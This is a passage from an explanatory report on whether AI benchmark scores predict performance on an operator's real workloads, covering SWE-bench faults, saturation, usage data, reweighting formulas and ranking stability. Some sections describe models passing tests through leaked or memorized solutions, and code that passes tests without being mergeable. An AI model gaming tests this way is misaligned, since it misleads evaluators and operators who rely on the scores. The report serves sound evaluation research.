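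Both reviews found a much higher rate of faults among the hardest tasks (35% in Brand and Denain's sample and 59% in OpenAI's) than in the benchmark as a whole. These tasks also separate the best models, because every good model solves the easy ones. A benchmark with a tolerable overall error rate can therefore be quite unreliable for ranking the best models.

The tests can also be too lenient, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which is based on a review by the projects' maintainers.

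Leaked answers were OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark. The tasks come from public code that AI developers use as training data, so a model may have been trained on both the problem and its solution. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to elicit details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced the original fix or specific task details for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

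Leakage can also help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact, from the project's release notes, that a later version had added this parameter.

The two faults affect an allocation differently. Suppose the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified matched the coding work of the company in the running example, and every model failed the 82 faulty ones. Large's coding score would fall from 0.80 to 0.669 and Medium's from 0.70 to 0.585. The gap would shrink to 0.084, still well above the tolerance of 0.03, so the company would keep using Large for coding. Now suppose only Medium had learned enough in training to pass 27 of the faulty tasks. Its score would rise to 0.639, just within the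 tolerance, and the company would move its coding to a model whose success rate on that work is 10 percentage points lower.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), passed the supposed ceiling. It scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier, according to the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*. Even if it solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not faulted, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. So most of the faulty tasks were possible, at least for a model that could guess or remember what the tests required. *Section 6*, a summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, reports that the gains on SWE-bench remained after Anthropic filtered out tasks that the model might have memorized, so memorized solutions probably don't explain the whole jump. The filtering may not rule out the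 kind of help GPT-5.2 had, since a model can know a parameter's name from release notes without remembering the fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation within months without naming a successor. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The top score and OpenAI's share of broken tasks add up to more than 100%, so models must be passing some tasks that OpenAI counts as broken.

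### A high score from a weak model

A saturated benchmark can also make a weak model look nearly as good as a strong one. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 small models on sorting each customer message into one of a fixed set of categories, called intents, which is the first step in many support systems. The test used eight sets of messages and gave the models no worked examples.

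On SNIPS, a set of home-assistant requests with only seven intents, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B, an older model, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 25.0% on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests with 60 intents. Its aggregate score over all eight sets was 0.208 (0.192 in the paper's ranking table), compared with 0.660 for the best model. A company that chose BLOOM-7B to save money, based on its SNIPS score, could find that it misdirects most messages.

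BLOOM-7B's SNIPS score is a reason for caution, because the model made about 43 times as many errors as the best model, which scored 99.8%. When scores are near the maximum, comparing failure rates can be more informative than comparing scores, although a failure rate based on one or two errors is very imprecise.

Ganesh and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the tested models exceed 80%. This measure can disagree with a test of whether the top five models tie. On MASSIVE, no model exceeded 80% and scores ranged from 0% to 71.8%, so Ganesh and colleagues recommend it as highly discriminating. But its top five models scored between 68.6% and 71.8%, and none of the ten comparisons between them was statistically significant. With the reduced item count, Akhtar and colleagues' index for MASSIVE would be about 0.95. MASSIVE can therefore separate strong models from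 weak ones but can't rank the strong ones. An operator choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one may only need to know whether each is strong or weak.

That comparison is hard to make because developers of the strongest models stop publishing scores on saturated benchmarks. Agarwal and Jain looked for published results from GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two other leading models, and found none on MATH-500, on the general-knowledge test MMLU or on two basic coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Smaller developers still report these scores. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would put it among the top five in Akhtar and colleagues' data. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, it scored 11.2% with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. An operator who had only the MATH-500 score could easily think the two models were equally capable.

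### When a tie at the top is useful

If a benchmark is sound and closely matches a workload, a tie near the maximum means that several models can do the work, and the operator can choose the cheapest. Akhtar and colleagues likewise say that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task. Brand and Denain wrote that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium problems in Python projects on their own. For an operator with that kind of work, knowing that several models are good enough may be more useful than knowing which is best.

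In the running example, summaries are such a workload, because Small trails Large by only 2 points. For every 1,000 requests across all the company's traffic, giving the summaries to Small instead of Large saves $2.70, but six fewer requests succeed.

The company still has to show that the gap is small, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that. In the earlier comparison of 95% with 93% on 500 items, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 5 points, and 5 points is well beyond a tolerance of 3 points. On 100,000 requests, it would mean 5,000 more failures.

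How much this uncertainty matters depends on the mistake it leads to. Suppose the company tests Large and Small on 500 summaries each, drawn from its real work, and the true gap is 2 points. There is about a 30% chance that the measured gap will exceed 3 points and rule Small out. The company would then overpay for its summaries but lose no quality. Giving the support work to Small would be more harmful, because Small trails Large there by 10 points. With 500 support requests per model, the chance of measuring a gap of 3 points or less is about 1 in 1,000. So a test of ordinary size can protect the company from choosing a cheap model that is much worse, even though it can't rank models that are nearly equal.

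Models that tie on a benchmark may still differ on messier requests. Ganesh and colleagues added random typing errors to the MASSIVE requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest score on the clean text, lost 11.7 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3, so Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 9.4 points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to one point behind. The researchers tried only one random set of errors, so the exact figures could change. But customers make typing errors, and an operator can easily add some to a test.

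Under the tolerance rule, a tie at 79% also favours the cheapest model. But models tied at 79% may fail on different requests, and an operator who could predict which model would succeed on each request might get much better results by dividing the work. When the best model already succeeds 99% of the time, dividing the work can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point, and the remaining reason to do it is to save money.

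## Do public benchmarks contain the work that deployed systems do?

A tie near the top of a benchmark saves an operator money only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the operator's requests. Researchers have compared the subjects benchmarks cover with the jobs people do, and AI companies have published figures on what people ask their models to do.

### Benchmarks compared with jobs

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks by job family, such as management or legal work, and by skill, such as getting information. They took the 23 job families and 41 skills from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities.

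The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but many tasks within a benchmark are alike, so the researchers drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches and stopped once new batches added few new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every job family and skill the task involved. It listed at least one job family for 91.2% of the tasks and at least one skill for 95.5%.

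The paper gives two different accounts of the human check of this sorting. According to the main text, two people reviewed 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% and 93%. These students graded answers that GPT-5 had already given, which probably raised agreement.

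Labels of this kind are hard to assign. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match chatbot conversations to O\*NET activities, and compared its labels with people's labels for 195 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, because most activities plainly don't apply to a given conversation. With labels this uncertain, small differences between categories mean little, but the differences that Wang and colleagues found are large.

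Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which by their count hold 7.6% of US employment. Management supplied 1.4% of the 19,179 mapped examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. (The total exceeds 10,288, presumably because one task can belong to several job families.) People do most of this neglected work on computers. They estimate that management is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%. They attribute the imbalance to benchmark makers' preference for work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

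The exact shares depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose and how they sampled them. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks and WebArena 812, but each contributed 300. Individual benchmarks also differ in how many of the 23 job families they touch. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, touches 11, while SWE-bench touches 3.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) did a similar exercise for banking. It matched 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to O\*NET's 41 general work activities, and those activities to 38 areas of a bank's business. Only 24 of the 41 activities had any benchmark. Some of the other 17, such as operating vehicles, don't matter to a bank choosing a language model, but the 17 also include negotiating, resolving conflicts, staffing and coaching. By contrast, more than 300 benchmarks tested processing information, and more than 300 tested making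 decisions and solving problems.

Wang and colleagues used the same 41 activities as their list of skills and found that benchmarks covered 35 of them (85.4%). Their count differs from Hudson's partly because Hudson assigned each benchmark to the activities it mainly tests, while Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 list every skill that each task involved. An activity can therefore count as covered in their study even if only a few tasks involve it. An operator can check whether a benchmark covers a workload by counting the relevant tasks.

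A benchmark also helps only if it has been run on the models being compared. Hudson found few published results on specialist compliance and finance tests, and advises treating scores in those areas as weak evidence. The framework is meant to produce a shortlist, which the bank would then test on representative data from its own use case.

### What people and companies ask models to do

Employment figures cover all the work people do, including work they don't use a model for. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US employment. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 7.6% comes from the same federal statistics, so the two probably count occupations differently.) The benchmarks' focus on computing looks much less odd when compared with that 30%. Management is still underrepresented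 by either measure, with 1.4% of benchmark examples against 7% of employment and 4% of Claude sessions.

Even within computing, benchmarks and usage can differ, because people ask for many kinds of output. In Claude's chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, code and technical work made up about a sixth of the outputs. Explanations were the most common single type at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. When Anthropic counted only work conversations, documents and reports were the most common type, at 20%.

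Consumers use ChatGPT quite differently. Practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and coding help has fallen to 4.6%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Only 32.2% of requests are for work, down from 51.6%, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. These figures come from OpenAI's data on personal accounts. OpenAI cautions in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the sample leaves out company accounts and Codex, its coding agent, so it probably understates business and technical use.

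OpenAI reports that writing and communication are the most common uses of company accounts, but that use differs by department. Almost half the messages from software and data teams concern code, 60% of those from IT and security teams ask for how-to guidance, and a tenth of those from finance teams involve analysis or calculation. OpenAI says that companies that build its models into their own software use them for assistants inside apps, coding tools and customer support, but it doesn't report how much each use accounts for. An operator's workloads are most likely to resemble those of these companies.

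Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft analyzed an older sample, 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, and found that people mostly wanted to find, understand and communicate information. Requests became more varied during those nine months. At the start, 20 kinds of goal made up three quarters of the activity, and by the end 28 did.

The mix of tasks people give Claude keeps changing. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in the three months to February 2026, according to The Decoder. PPC Land reports that from August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai but rose by 14% among customers who connect their own software to Claude. Some changes last only days. Personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, and on April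 14, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Usage is also a biased standard for judging benchmarks, because people tend to stop asking for things that models do badly. Anthropic found that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, and many survey respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. A benchmark built to match today's usage would therefore contain little of the work that a better model might take over. Usage is still the better guide for deciding which model should handle current requests, and an operator's own request counts are better still, because a provider's average doesn't describe a particular company's support desk.

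### Requests on the same subject can still differ

Requests about the same subject may differ greatly in length. In Anthropic's data, work conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. A coding score from short exercises is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a job that involves a whole application.

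Tasks also differ in how much the user has specified. The text of a document largely determines its translation, but a request for a website leaves the model many choices. Benchmark makers need results they can check, so they tend to write complete instructions. A customer may write only that the app has stopped working, and a good response might be to ask for more details.

Prompts also vary with users' language and location. In an English-only sample of chatbot prompts, those from different regions differed in cultural references and showed signs of second-language English. Requests to make, analyze or find images and other media account for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

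Many benchmarks pose one question and grade one answer, but real requests often arrive in the middle of a conversation. The median Claude chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article has a single human prompt, after which the agent works by itself. The chat user needs a model that keeps track of corrections, while the Claude Code user needs one that makes sensible decisions unsupervised.

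Agents add the results of their tools to this history. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, describe agents that make tens to hundreds of model calls per task, each with a longer context than the last. When they replayed recorded agent sessions on their own servers, the servers handled about half the simultaneous sessions and about 60% of the throughput that public usage records had suggested. This measures serving capacity, not answer quality. But an operator that runs its own models pays for the extra servers, so a mismatch between test requests and real ones can distort the price in an allocation rule as well as the quality.

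Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, the tools or the worker's role change. In their example, one grant reviewer receives a file of evidence that someone else has selected, while another has to search a whole archive and select the evidence. Most task lists would count both as the same type of task, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

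The tests may also check less than the job requires. Hua and colleagues examined the 25 public integration tasks of APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a program could alter the source data and still pass. In one task, the model has to upload a table of users. Six tests check, for example, whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original. Even an operator whose requests were all uploads of this kind would learn little from that score about whether the model keeps records accurate.

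### What happens when the prompts change?

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how prompts vary over time, between groups of users and between places. The abstract of their study, LENS, reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", but this figure does not mean that models lost almost three quarters of their quality.

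The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million requests from people who shared their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum used English opening messages from April 2023 to May 2024 and the models' answers. They divided this data by 12 periods, 8 groups of users (based on how early they joined and how much they wrote) and 9 places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

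They then paired the sets to make 192 settings, each with one set for training and another for testing. For each setting, they trained two copies of the same small model. One copy learned from the training set, for example prompts from Tokyo. The other, the matched copy, learned from prompts of the kind used in the test, for example prompts from California. Both copies answered the same 100 test prompts, which neither had seen in training, and GPT-4o picked the better answer to each prompt or declared a tie. The researchers did this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

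The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched copy lost. The similarity score in the next table runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

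The 73% is the average of the three loss rates. It measures how often the mismatched copy gave the worse answer, but not how much worse the answers were. A copy that was slightly worse on every prompt would have a loss rate of 100%.

The result for time is modest. The mismatched copy won nearly as often as it lost, though it lost more often as its training data got older. The two copies also shared much of their training data, because the matched copy could learn from all earlier periods as well. The other two results are surprisingly lopsided for copies of one model. Differences between the prompts can't fully explain this, because prompts differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the mismatched copy lost twice as often in the user-group comparison. One possible reason is that heavy users often reuse the same template, so the matched copy may have learned from near-copies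 of the test prompts.

These results matter most to a company that trains its own small model on past requests. If it opens the service to a new group of customers, it will probably need their data too. The evidence is weaker for an operator choosing among ready-made models, because the study didn't compare different models' scores before and after a change. It does show that prompts change. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. An operator's test set from last year may therefore be out of date even if users still ask about the same subjects.

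### Reweighting a benchmark to match the workload

An operator can correct for a difference in subject mix if the benchmark reports a separate score for each type of task. A benchmark's overall score is an average that reflects its own mix. To estimate a model's average on real traffic, the operator replaces that mix with its own:

S(k) = Σⱼ w(j) · s(k, j).

Here s(k, j) is model k's score on tasks of type j, w(j) is that type's share of the operator's requests, and the shares add up to 1. Hudson uses the same kind of weighted average to combine work activities into scores for areas of banking. By default, all activities in an area have equal weight, which assumes that they make up equal shares of the work.

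Suppose a benchmark consists of 70% coding, 10% support and 20% summaries, and its scores on each type equal the true quality figures in the running example. Large's overall score is then

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.834,

and Small's is

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.575.

The company's real traffic is 20% coding, 50% support and 30% summaries.

| Model | Average with the benchmark's mix | Average with the real mix |
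|---|---:|---:|
| Large | 0.834 | 0.886 |
| Medium | 0.760 | 0.853 |
| Small | 0.575 | 0.760 |
| Large's lead over Small | 0.259 | 0.126 |

Large leads Small by 25.9 points on the benchmark but by 12.6 points on the company's requests. Large would lead with any mix, because it is better at all three types, but the size of the lead still matters if the company wants one model for everything. Large costs $9 more than Small per 1,000 requests. With the benchmark's mix, the company would get 259 more successes for that $9, at about 3.5 cents each. With its own mix, it gets 126 more, at about 7.1 cents each.

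If the company plans to divide the work, it shouldn't use either average to choose a model for a single workload. Large leads by 12.6 points overall but by only 2 points in summaries, so a company that relied on the overall lead would pay for Large unnecessarily when it needed summaries. Of the two allocation rules, only the budget rule needs the weights. A benchmark that publishes only an overall score helps little with either rule.

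The weights have to be shares of requests, because the quality table counts successes per request. Shares of tokens would give too much weight to coding if coding requests are long. Shares of users would also mislead. TechInformed reports that in OpenAI's study of organizations, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing at least once in a week, but that doesn't mean half of all messages were for that work. The company also has to update the weights. If a tenth of its traffic moved from support to coding, Large's lead over Small would grow from 12.6 to 15.1 points.

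Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the benchmark has few tasks of a type that the operator handles often. If the benchmark in the example had 500 tasks, only 50 would be support requests, but they would determine half of the reweighted score. The standard error of Large's average would then be 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for 500 tasks drawn in the company's proportions. About 185 tasks drawn in those proportions would give the same precision as the reweighted benchmark.

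### When reweighting fails

The formula can't be used when the benchmark omits a type of task. If it contained no support requests, half of the company's traffic would have no score. The known half would contribute 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076 to Large's lead over Small. The missing half could add or subtract up to 0.5, so the benchmark alone wouldn't establish which model was better overall.

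A common shortcut is to scale up the remaining weights until they add up to 1, here to 0.4 for coding and 0.6 for summaries. This gives Large a lead of 15.2 points, close to the correct 12.6. But the shortcut assumes that the lead in support equals the average lead in the other two workloads, and the data give no reason to assume this. The result is close here only because the true lead in support happens to be 10 points. Hudson's method instead gives no score to a banking area that has no benchmark, so the bank can see where it has to run its own tests. A router trained on benchmarks has a similar gap when a request concerns a subject missing from its training data, but it still picks a model.

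Reweighting can fail even when the benchmark has enough tasks of each type the operator needs. The formula assumes that, within each type, a model succeeds as often on the benchmark's tasks as on the operator's. Suppose the benchmark's support requests are short and complete, while many of the company's customers leave out details or refer to earlier messages. Large, Medium and Small might score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 on the benchmark's requests, although their true quality on the company's requests is 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80.

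With the correct weights, Large's lead over Small would then appear to be 8.6 points. More importantly, the minimum for support under the tolerance rule would be 0.92, so Small would pass and the company would give half its traffic to a model that fails one support request in five. No choice of weights can prevent this, because the error is in the support scores.

The company could split support into finer types, such as complete questions, incomplete questions and requests that continue an earlier conversation, and weight each separately. This works if the benchmark contains every type and the company knows what share of its traffic each makes up. But each split leaves fewer benchmark tasks per type and makes it more likely that the benchmark lacks one of the types. The models may also rank in the same order on the company's work as on the benchmark, even if their scores differ, but the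 company can find that out only by testing them on that work.

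## Do scores and rankings hold up on the actual task?

A benchmark result may apply only partly to an operator's own work. Every model might score 30 points lower there but keep its rank, or the ranking might stay the same while the best model's lead shrinks from ten points to one. How much this matters depends on what the operator has to decide.

### What each allocation rule needs

Neither allocation rule needs accurate absolute scores. The lemma on shared errors shows that a benchmark can understate every model's quality on a workload by 30 points without making the allocation worse. An operator does need accurate absolute scores for other decisions, such as whether any model is good enough for a job or how many people to pay to check the output.

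An accurate ranking isn't enough to apply either rule. In the running example, the order is Large, Medium, Small on all three workloads, so the ranking gives the company no reason to treat coding differently from summaries. A ranking alone is enough only for an operator who wants the best model at any price.

Both rules depend on the gaps between models on the same workload. The tolerance rule compares each gap with a fixed number of points, so the gaps have to be the right size. If a benchmark shrinks every gap by the same factor, the tolerance rule can give the wrong allocation, as it did with the lenient judge in the earlier example, but the budget rule would still give the right one. The budget rule can go wrong when a benchmark shrinks the gaps on some workloads more than on others.

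Researchers have mostly studied whether absolute scores and rankings hold up. There is less evidence about gaps, although allocation depends on them most.

### From passing tests to merged code

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared scores on SWE-bench Verified with whether a project's maintainers would accept, or merge, the models' code changes. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

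The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, where they normally work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested revisions and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the models to get their changes accepted.

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. When maintainers reviewed the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, they found a valid fix for only one task. However, OpenAI found many overly strict tests among the benchmark's harder tasks.

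Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR got similar results when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

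METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might solve many of the style problems. METR also doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The study covers one benchmark and one agent program. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on and may have recognized some of the human changes. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models could have quite different acceptance rates.

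If every model had lost 24 points, the loss wouldn't affect an allocation, but some models lost far more than others. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept the four Claude models, the average difference fell from 24.2 to 20.6 points. If the averages give each model equal weight, GPT-5 must have lost about

5 × 24.2 − 4 × 20.6 = 38.6 points.

GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks (64%), about 10 points above the average of the Claude models. But its adjusted acceptance rate works out to about 26%, about 7 points below their average of 33%. A likely reason is that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality in METR's breakdown of the rejections. These figures are rough because there were only 95 tasks per model.

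METR draws no conclusion about whether the order of the models changed. The averages suggest that the order changed, since GPT-5 had passed more tests than three of the four Claude models, but they don't prove it. The gaps between models certainly changed. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, a lead of more than 9 points, yet the share of changes that maintainers would merge was barely higher for Opus 4. An operator with a tolerance of 3 points would have paid for Opus 4 because of its test scores and got little more mergeable code.

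### Rankings that changed

Rank correlation is the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) studied whether models that do well on commonsense benchmarks also do well on other tasks that require common sense. They tested 23 open models from 2022 to 2024 on four well-known benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight further tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm, indirect requests or a character's false beliefs.

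Models' ranks on a benchmark differed from their ranks on a task by an average of 5.7 to 7.3 places, depending on the benchmark and the scoring method. Two unrelated rankings would differ by an average of about 7.7 places. On average, about one or fewer of the top three models on a benchmark were also in the top three on a task. Revising the benchmarks to remove faulty or ambiguous questions didn't make them better predictors.

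The benchmarks did predict performance fairly well on two of the tasks, one about false beliefs, where the correlation with the WinoGrande benchmark was 0.88, and one about the physical plausibility of short stories. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks most resemble the benchmarks because a model has to pick the alternative that fits the facts. On a task about implied meaning, models that did better on some of the benchmarks tended to do worse.

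Noise probably accounts for part of this disorder, because the eight tasks have between 31 and about 200 items each, too few to rank 23 models reliably. The tasks are also academic tests, and the researchers scored the probability a model gave to each answer option instead of its written answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it predicts than it is for any conclusion about customer requests.

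Rankings were much more stable in a benchmark for the German public sector. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on summarizing and question answering, first with public datasets alone and then with its own data from German public administration added.

| Task | Rank correlation | Average move (places) | Models that moved 5 places or more | Top-ten models in common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
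| Summaries | 0.914 | 3.5 | 12 of 39 | 7 |
| Question answering | 0.877 | 4.2 | 16 of 39 | 6 |

If two rankings of 39 models were unrelated, a model's position would differ by 13 places on average. But the second ranking includes all the public data that produced the first, so these correlations overstate the agreement between public and internal data. Small samples have the opposite effect. One internal dataset has 40 examples and counts as much as public ones with more than 800, so some of the movement between the rankings is noise.

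Models near the top moved more than those near the bottom, which makes the rankings less useful to an operator choosing among the best. In question answering, the top model's score was statistically indistinguishable from those of 15 others. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend treating the question-answering ranks as broad tiers, which would still let an operator rule out the weak models.

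Even two sets of test items on the same subject can rank models differently. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for items relevant to a use described in a sentence. For each of several uses, they ranked eight models on a benchmark made for that use and again on the items the tool had found. They included only uses for which people had judged the items at least partly relevant on average. The two rankings agreed for some uses, but for others they differed by more than the small number of items could explain, and some were partly reversed.

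Models that led on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked almost last on the same subject when the format changed and they had to choose the best continuation of a text. In other cases, items grouped under one name tested different skills, such as solving a logic puzzle and helping with a crossword, or required a model to apply knowledge in a particular situation. An operator can look for such differences by comparing a few dozen test items with its own requests.

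Averaging several benchmarks helps, but the method matters. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) checked the ranking from a leaderboard of nine agent benchmarks against four benchmarks outside it. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares models two at a time. With a plain average of the scores, tau was 0.463, meaning about 73% of pairs were in the same order on the leaderboard and the outside benchmarks. When the researchers instead estimated each model's ability with a statistical method that separates it from the effects of particular tasks, benchmarks and agent software, tau rose to 0.789, or about 89% of pairs.

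Three of these four checks involved only six or seven models. The fourth used 20 models on SWE-bench Verified, and tau rose from 0.565 to 0.765. The leaderboard includes a small version of SWE-bench Verified, so even this check is a fairly easy test of whether the ranking holds on new work.

### Rankings that held

The best evidence that rankings can hold comes from image classification. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in computer vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reviews studies that tested ImageNet models on new data. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test by following the original method of collecting images. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. In another study, 16 models kept almost exactly the same order when researchers moved them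 from ImageNet to other classification tasks.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better but not about how often a model will be right elsewhere. They also report that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures could reasonably have several labels, although the test accepts only one. When experts supplied all the acceptable labels, the differences between models shrank. An operator applying the tolerance rule to the original scores might have paid for an advantage that came partly from guessing which of several acceptable labels the test counted as correct.

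Rankings also held across collections of library texts. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) compared 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and sort them. The models sorted texts by subject in three collections: documents that language models had written for the test, passages from old books on Project Gutenberg, and real catalogue records from university libraries. The rank correlation between the models' results was 0.870 for the artificial documents and the books, 0.765 for the artificial documents and the catalogue records, and 0.958 for the books and the records. Agreement was similar when the models had to search, group or pair the texts.

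The scores themselves didn't hold up on the actual task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 21 models in one part of the study averaged 0.80 on the artificial documents, 0.43 on the books and 0.52 on the catalogue records. A library that used the first figure to predict how well models would do on its own catalogue would greatly overestimate them.

These correlations partly reflect the wide range of models in each study. Almost any test can tell a very weak model from a very strong one, and every such pair raises the correlation. When Bommarito dropped three weak models, the lowest of the correlations fell from 0.765 to 0.655. An early run with nine small models gave a correlation of 0.45 between sorting by subject and sorting by genre, compared with 0.815 for the full set. Successive ImageNet models were also often far apart, as the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57% in five years. An operator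 choosing among three similar models should therefore expect a benchmark to rank them less reliably than a correlation of 0.9 suggests.

### One general factor behind most scores

Rankings may agree across very different tests because most tests measure largely the same thing. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated scores. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, a single quantity, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models.

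Several recent analyses found that a single component accounted for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The share was 79.4% in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which used 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, including four on professional work or tool use. It was 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

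A model's average score is a good first guess at how it will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. When Zhu predicted scores on each of the four work-related benchmarks from the average of the other eleven, the predictions accounted for 77% of the variation. The typical error was still 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the usual spread among models on the leaderboard. The average can separate models that are far apart, but the models on an operator's shortlist may differ by less than this error.

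A general factor also looks stronger when a leaderboard mixes old and new models. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error included no reduction. An operator usually chooses among current models, so the strengths that the general factor leaves out may matter more than the headline percentages suggest.

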